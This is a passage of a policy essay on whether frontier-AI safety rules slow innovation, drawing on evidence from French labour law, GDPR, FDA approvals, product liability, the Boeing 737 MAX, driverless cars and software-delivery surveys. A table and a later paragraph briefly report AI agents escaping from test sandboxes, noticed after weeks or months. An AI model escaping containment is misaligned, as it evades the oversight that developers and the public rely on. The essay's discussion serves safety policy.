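Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

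Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the plan would give evaluators with close ties to Anthropic control over its rivals. It also quotes a critic who claims that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic sets the computing threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, although today's frontier models take about 10<sup>27</sup>. If so, the rules would cover developers that use 1% as much computing as the leaders, although Amodei says they are aimed at frontier companies. The objection about evaluators applies less to principle 2 if a government agency does the testing itself.

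### The case for relying on existing law

Existing law, on which Huang relies, has some advantages over all these bills. It already applies and has no computing threshold that could become outdated. Courts can hold a company liable for a harm that no legislator foresaw, whereas a statute that lists four risks may not cover others. Liability law costs a careful developer little if it harms nobody, but the developer would have to pay for audits regardless. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that the government can stop a release quickly under powers it already has.

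That suspension is also a reason for a new law. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government is relying on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and may be legally questionable, and that the affected company gets no due process. A statute could say what evidence the government needs, how long it has to decide, and how a company can appeal.

An unchanged law can also become less effective as technology changes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes this point about surveillance in an interview with Persuasion. American law restricts the government's collection of private data more than its analysis of data it has bought. That mattered less when a person had to do the analysis, because following an ordinary citizen was rarely worth an analyst's time. AI agents can do the analysis with far less human effort, so the same law now protects privacy less.

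In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that liability alone is not enough and regulation is also needed, but that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Liability does fall short when a harm is larger than everything the company owns, because the company can't pay for it. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. Whether the benefits of mandatory testing would outweigh its drawbacks is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from other industries.

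### Fixed costs and small firms

Economists often study regulation through natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some firms or products but not to similar ones. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, the difference between them is the effect of the rule.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, studies France, where firms with 50 or more employees had to meet many extra labour rules, such as setting up committees to represent their workers. A firm with 48 employees that invents something and grows past the threshold has to pay to comply with them. Aghion and colleagues found that firms just below 50 employees were less likely to patent. When demand in their export markets grew, these firms also increased their patenting less than other firms did.

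"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" estimates that French labor rules for firms with 50 or more employees acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Firms made fewer minor improvements, but radical inventions did not fall similarly, perhaps because a big enough invention justifies growing past 50 employees. The comparison of firms around that threshold is persuasive, but the figure for the whole economy depends on a model. The paper also measures innovation by patents, which miss much of what firms invent, and the committees of workers that the rules require have little in common with safety tests.

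Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps left the market and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a market model, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

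The simplest explanation is that compliance costs about the same for a small app as for a large one. If it takes $3,000 of a developer's time, an app that earns $2,000 disappears and one that earns $2 million stays. Many of the apps that left had few users, so counting them overstates the harm. But developers can't easily predict which new apps will become popular, so halving the number of new apps may also remove some future successes.

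This study has no good comparison group, because the law affected apps almost everywhere. Google tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which could have contributed to the fall, as could anything else that changed that year. The estimated loss to consumers leaves out whatever they gained in privacy.

Medical device regulation is closer to mandatory testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, with the strictest approval process for Class III. In a 2010 industry-backed survey by Josh Makower and colleagues, device makers reported that bringing a device to market cost an average of $94 million through the strictest route and $31 million through the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class.

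Parker Rogers's working paper *Regulating the Innovators* compares device types before and after such moves with similar types that did not move. Deregulated types attracted more new firms and more patents, the patents were better by his measures, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. However, the FDA presumably deregulates devices that it has good reason to think are safe, so the results can't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for heart valves.

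For an AI law, the effect of a fixed cost depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations costs $1 billion and the price per calculation is the same for smaller runs. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million per model, they add:

| Calculations in training | Training cost | Added by compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | $100 million | 5% |
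| 10<sup>25</sup> | $10 million | 50% |

The dispute about 10<sup>25</sup> therefore matters, even though the leading companies would bear a trivial burden at either threshold. A supporter quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office says that the FRONTIER Act ties coverage to large investments in research so that smaller firms can keep building products. That would avoid most of the damage Janssen and colleagues found, though a developer slightly below the threshold would still have a reason to stay there.

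### Delay, and what happens when a reviewer has a deadline

For a company with billions in revenue, a delay can cost far more than compliance paperwork. If a new model would add $20 billion a year in revenue, a mandatory test that delays its release by 30 days postpones $1.6 billion, more than 300 times the $5 million for compliance. The company loses less if its rivals have to wait too, because fewer customers will leave, but customers still go without the better model for a month.

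Legislators can limit delay by giving the reviewer a deadline, as Congress did for drugs in 1992. Drug companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications within a set time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 10% of those approved just before the deadline would be.

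The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are withdrawn. The FDA also challenged the data, and the researchers published a correction, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact ratio. The study also doesn't prove that hurrying caused the problems. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs they doubt most, so riskier drugs might be approved close to the deadline even if nobody rushed. Yet drugs approved just before the deadline also had higher odds of later getting the FDA's most serious warning label, which is consistent with reviewers running out of time to settle their doubts.

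A drug isn't automatically approved when the regulator misses its deadline, but one proposed framework for frontier AI would be weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan under which CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, would test models before release but could not block them. A developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time, so a slow evaluation would not delay the release or protect anyone.

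How often that happened would depend on CAISI's budget. According to Vedomosti, the summer's bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each produced a model every nine weeks, CAISI would have about 29 models a year to test and at most $3.4 million for each. Supporting an upper bound of one failure in a million would take three million one-hour agent tests, which would cost $12 million. More money for CAISI would probably reduce both delay and danger.

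### Liability

Lawsuits can discourage innovation even when the companies being sued have done nothing wrong. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on them, then stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers also became wary.

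Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo measured the effect on inventors in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose makers didn't depend on these suppliers in the same way. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to patents for the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting of new polymers didn't change significantly.

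DuPont left the implant market because implants brought in a tiny part of its revenue but accounted for a large part of its legal risk. AI developers could leave some markets for the same reason. A developer that earned $1 million from makers of surgical robots and faced $100 million in possible claims would have good reason to refuse their business, although it would keep building models. Someone who gives away an open-weight model earns nothing from its users, and so might stop publishing models altogether. Amodei's suggestion that courts should apportion responsibility by fault would help, but it may not be enough to keep suppliers in a market, since DuPont left even though it won in court.

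Liability can also make products safer. Rogers found that serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not rise measurably after deregulation, and for some device types the rate of harmful events fell. He attributes this to makers taking more care because they faced more lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that approval through the strictest federal process blocks many lawsuits under state law, so a maker can lose that protection when its device leaves Class III.

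This is the best evidence here for Huang's view that liability can substitute for regulation. It also supports Amodei's insistence that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits, since immunity would remove the incentive that seems to have protected patients. But a defective device injures people one at a time, its maker can usually afford to compensate them, and the victims know which product they used. These conditions may not hold for a cyberattack by an escaped agent. The databases of device injuries also miss many cases, and a few years of reports would probably not reveal a once-in-a-generation danger.

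### Customer trust

A safety rule could increase innovation by giving customers a reason to trust the product. In Akerlof's used-car market, a reliable inspection would bring back the good cars. Likewise, an AI laboratory that takes unusual care might sell more if a government test confirmed that care.

None of these studies measures trust directly, though two give some hints. Rogers found more innovation after the FDA relaxed its approval requirements. If customers had valued the stricter approval very highly, demand should have fallen and made inventing less attractive. Janssen and colleagues estimated that app use would fall under the GDPR, whereas it might have risen if the law had made people much more confident in apps. In both cases, the change in costs seems to have outweighed any change in trust.

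Neither hint applies easily to frontier AI. Doctors can learn about a device from colleagues and journals, while few app users read a privacy policy. A bank deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its accounts has more to lose than an app user and less information than a doctor, so it might pay a lot for a test it trusted. Even then, the bank's trust would do little to protect other people the agent might harm.

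### Rules for a handful of very large developers

The laws and bills above target companies unlike most of those in the studies. Small firms account for many of the largest effects, so a rule that exempts them should reduce innovation less. The table pairs each study with the AI rule it most resembles.

| What the researchers studied | Firms most affected | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| French labour rules | Those just under 50 employees | A computing threshold, for developers just below it |
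| The GDPR | Makers of small apps | A rule for everyone who builds on a model |
| Lighter device approval | Small and inexperienced makers | Mandatory testing with power to block |
| Lawsuits against DuPont | Implant makers that needed its materials | Liability for suppliers and open-weight developers |
| Drug-review deadlines | The reviewer | A government test with a time limit |

Device approval is the closest match to what Amodei proposes and the strongest evidence here that such a process reduces innovation. The comparison probably overstates the effect of fixed costs on a frontier developer, since a $94 million process could stop a start-up but would be a small expense for a company worth more than $1 trillion. It could understate the effect of delay, because a device may sell for years while a frontier model may face a better rival within months.

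None of these rules tried to slow innovation, either. The FDA delays devices to check them, and would have no reason to delay them if it could check them overnight. Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds, by contrast, are meant to slow AI progress. If a study found that they had, it would show that the law worked as intended, and the question would be whether the extra safety was worth the slower progress.

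### Estimates for AI laws themselves

No one has yet produced a sound estimate of how much any AI safety law slows frontier development. The most prominent figure comes from CCIA, a technology trade group, which calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the calculation rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The calculation therefore assumes the size of the effect instead of measuring it. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, and only a few of the 131 that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 could have been about frontier safety.

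Researchers would struggle to produce much better evidence at present, because California's law is less than a year old and New York's has not taken effect. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect, so their effects can never be measured. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the replacement dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

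Comparing states wouldn't work well even with more time. Lawfare points out that developers don't train separate versions of their leading models for each state, so a California rule that changes training also changes the model that Texans use. Progress would look the same in both states whether the law had slowed it by 20% or not at all. Comparing Europe with the United States is also difficult, because a company that launches a product late in Europe may be worried about privacy or competition law rather than safety law. Apple blamed competition law when it held back some AI features there in 2024. A late launch is also weak evidence of when the company will invent its next product.

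The French study suggests a better test. If a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is burdensome, an unusual number of models should appear just below it. Researchers could look for such a cluster and check whether it grows after New York's law takes effect, if developers report how much computing they use. This would measure the burden on developers near the threshold. Only about five companies are at the frontier, so researchers may never be able to separate a law's effect on them from the effects of other events in the same year.

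### Whether the public would accept slower progress

Opinion polls find strong support for AI safety rules even if they slow development. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reports a survey of US adults by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In the survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI to develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose the rules.

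Voters may also have acted on such views. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The pollsters didn't ask whether voters would accept slower progress, and someone angry about a data centre raising their electricity bill may have no opinion on model testing.

The Gallup result measures a preference for safety, but not how much people would sacrifice for it. Gallup didn't tell respondents how much slower AI would develop, how much safer it would be, or what they would have to give up. Someone who supported safety rules in the poll might accept a one-month delay to every new model but reject a rule that postponed a cancer treatment by five years. Pollsters could find out more by telling some respondents that the rules would delay new medicines by a month,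 and others that the delay would be a year or five years. If support stayed near 80% however long the delay, people would either care enormously about safety or not be taking the delay seriously.

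## Evidence from aircraft, driverless cars and software delivery

Poll respondents can only imagine trading speed for safety, but some industries have long records of doing it or trying to avoid it. Both sides of the AI dispute appeal to these records. Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his template for regulating AI. Huang's view that speed and safety are a false choice closely resembles the conclusion of a well-known series of software surveys that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. Driverless cars are a useful third case because, like AI models, they cannot be tested in every situation they will meet.

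### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator has to certify the design of a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. In the United States, the manufacturer must show the FAA through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the aircraft meets detailed safety rules. For a fault that could destroy the aircraft, the usual target is a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low, so designers rely on duplication. If a system uses a single sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours, it has no backup when that sensor fails, but with two such sensors, the chance of both failing independently in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

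Boeing added new software, MCAS, to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March, killing 157.

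The fullest official account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It describes heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing cut 2,000 hours from checks that changes to the aircraft's electronics had not broken anything. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

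The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives. Four of them knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to share the result. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

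In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Relying on one sensor was bad engineering, but Boeing had the skill to avoid it. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and in 2015 an authorised representative had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Commercial pressure and weak oversight better explain why the fault remained.

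An engineering misjudgement also weakened the oversight that might have caught it. Boeing's engineers had not classed MCAS as critical to safety, so the FAA examined it less closely. Better enforcement alone might not have been enough, because the government's own guidance contained the mistaken assumption about how pilots would react. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules.

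Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the MAX as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Boeing did face that pressure, but it was not simply regulating itself, because the FAA could have refused the certificate. The case is better evidence that a regulator with strong legal powers can fail when it depends on the company for information. That risk applies as much to Amodei's plan as to Huang's. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are in a stronger position than Boeing's representatives were, because they work for METR and can publish what they find.

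China, the European Union and Canada, among others, grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The plane stayed out of American service for about 20 months. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. Boeing had estimated the cost at over $18 billion in January 2020.

A more careful design would almost certainly have been cheaper and, over the life of the programme, faster. Huang could reasonably cite this as a case where Boeing didn't have to choose between speed and safety. But the prospect of such a loss didn't make Boeing careful enough. If a manager in 2016 had put the chance of a grounding at 1%, the expected loss from an $18 billion grounding would have been $180 million, while the cost of a delay or extra pilot training was certain.

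### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. At the time, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

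Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths. Driverless cars with a 20% lower death rate would cause about 44, but chance could plausibly account for that difference. The same hundred cars would need nearly 230 years to drive that far, and would then have only about an even chance of producing a statistically convincing result.

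Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. They recommended developing other test methods and adaptable rules. The difficulty is much smaller for crashes of every kind, which are far more common. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) responded to a colleague's estimate that 100 cars covering 10,000 miles each would be enough. He added that the cars must encounter the same range of conditions, with the same frequency, as cars with human drivers.

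California lets companies test their own driverless cars but requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles for tests on public roads, so the state can stop a test as well as a commercial service. As with AI, a test can do harm. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian even though a human safety operator was on board.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded its driverless service gradually, opening it to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By January 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same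 distance.

The researchers worked for Waymo, but their paper passed peer review, and outsiders can check much of the data because companies must report such crashes to the federal government. Serious crashes were rare enough to leave the exact percentage uncertain. The data could show very little about deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national rate. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about deaths. The evidence on injuries arrived sooner than their headline suggests, although Waymo still had to put its cars on the road to collect it.

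Cruise, owned by General Motors, tried to expand faster than Waymo. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

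Cruise had a software fix within weeks but took much longer to repair its relations with regulators. A law firm it hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only cause.

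Waymo kept operating throughout. This is some evidence for case-by-case enforcement, because the state stopped one company without slowing its more careful rival, which a pause on all companies can't do. It is weaker evidence that going slowly benefits a company, since Waymo had started years earlier and had a richer parent. Waymo has also had to recall its software, including in 2024 after one of its cars hit a utility pole.

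### Software delivery

Most software companies test their own products and don't need anyone's permission to release them. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys people who work on software about their releases. It measures speed by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team deploys changes, and how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the share of deployments that need an immediate fix and the share that a team makes only because something has broken.

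DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) sorts the teams of nearly 5,000 survey respondents into seven types. The two best types, with 20% of respondents each, are faster and more stable than average, while another 10% of respondents work in teams that struggle with both speed and stability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between the two is a myth.

Speed and stability are less closely linked in the other types. One group, with 15% of respondents, is very stable but slower than most. DORA's example of speed without stability is a group it describes as slow in the same document. Still, many teams in the survey are both fast and stable, which shows that the combination is possible.

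A lower failure rate among faster teams doesn't show that a particular team can speed up without more failures. Suppose one team has excellent automated tests, deploys 20 times a month and sees 5% of its deployments fail. Another has poor tests, deploys four times a month and sees 20% fail. Suppose also that rushing to deploy 50% more often doubles each team's failure rate, to 10% and 40%. The faster team still has the lower rate because its tests are better, but a manager who ordered the second team to hurry would get more failures.

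Some of the correlation may also arise because DORA counts failures per deployment. Suppose a team has 20 changes to release, each with a 1% chance of containing a fault. Releasing them together means one deployment with an 18% chance of failing, while releasing them separately means 20 deployments with a 1% chance each. The failure rate is much lower with separate releases, but the expected number of faults is the same. The real benefit of small deployments is that when one fails, the team knows immediately which change to undo.

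AI tools offer a better test of what happens when teams speed up, because many teams adopted them within a few years. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. *DORA 2025* found that AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability (Harvey, 2025). Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

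DORA looked for but found no evidence to support the argument that more failures don't matter if AI helps teams fix them quickly. Instability did as much damage to products and the people working on them where AI use was high as where it was low. These results are correlations, and they depend on people judging their own work accurately. DORA cites a METR study in which AI tools made developers 19% slower, though the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

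CircleCI (2026), which sells tools for testing and releasing code, avoids that problem by using records of 28 million automated runs in September 2025. Activity rose by an average of 59% in a year. It nearly doubled for the top 5% of teams but rose only 4% for the median team. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, adds that the median team did 15% more work on separate copies of its code and 7% less on the main version, from which teams normally release. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Both companies sell help with such problems, and it is unclear from the records how much of the change was due to AI.

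Google's later research suggests that the difficulty may be temporary. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), Google found that organisations often become less productive when they first adopt AI, because developers need time to learn, they have more code to check, and testing and approval become bottlenecks. An organisation that expands its testing can speed up again. This supports Huang's claim that better engineering lets speed and safety rise together, but it also means testing has to expand before it is safe to go faster.

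### Quick feedback, reversible failures and clear standards

Software teams can move fast partly because they can tolerate failures. About 57% of DORA's respondents said their teams usually restore service within a day of a failed change, and 21% said within an hour. Fewer than 10% said that under 2% of their changes fail. An airline with a 2% failure rate would lose its licence, but a shop whose website fails for 20 minutes can restore the old version.

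The table compares these industries with some of the ways in which frontier AI can fail.

| Failure | How soon people notice | Whether they can undo it | Standard for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update | Often within hours | Usually | The service works as before |
| Driverless-car crash | At once, though rates take millions of miles to measure | No, but each crash harms few people | Human drivers' crash rates |
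| Fault in an airliner's design | Sometimes only after a crash | No, but regulators can ground the fleet | Detailed certification rules |
| AI product ignores harmless instructions | Usually soon, because customers complain | Usually, if the company hosts the model | Partial, since instructions can be ambiguous |
| AI agent escapes from a test | After 12 days at OpenAI and about three months at Anthropic | Partly | Clear: it reaches nothing outside the test |
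| AI helps to cause a mass-casualty attack | Possibly only when it happens | No | No agreed level of acceptable risk |

For ordinary product faults, frontier AI has much of what lets software teams go fast, so Huang's advice should work fairly well. Escapes from tests are harder to handle because companies have been slow to notice them, even though the standard is as clear as any in engineering. Better monitoring could help companies notice them sooner without slowing research much. For the worst harms, a company can't rely on fixing a model after release, because the damage may already be enormous.

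Aviation learns from near misses so that it depends less on disasters for its lessons. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain later reported some warnings but not the use of the cut-off switches, so the next crew didn't learn what had saved the flight. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes an AI equivalent of aviation's confidential database of near misses. The database could record, for example, an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox but does no damage, and other companies could then check their own sandboxes for the same hole.

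Kasirzadeh also argues that aircraft standards grew out of decades of learning from failures, and that AI standards could develop the same way. The comparison is persuasive only for failures that the industry and the public can survive.

Waymo's gradual expansion also applies only partly to AI. A restricted release limits who can misuse a model, but not where it can do harm. A car that operates only in Phoenix can't crash in Boston, whereas an agent used by one customer can attack any computer it can connect to.

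The faster a company replaces its models, the less it can learn from each one. Suppose a fault takes an average of 20 weeks of use to appear, with the same chance of appearing each week. A company that replaces its model every nine weeks has a 36% chance of seeing the fault before the next model arrives. With 18 weeks between models, the chance rises to 59%. Some of what a company learns from one model applies to its successor, and more users would expose common faults sooner. But when a new model behaves differently from the old one, part of the old model's safety record no longer applies.
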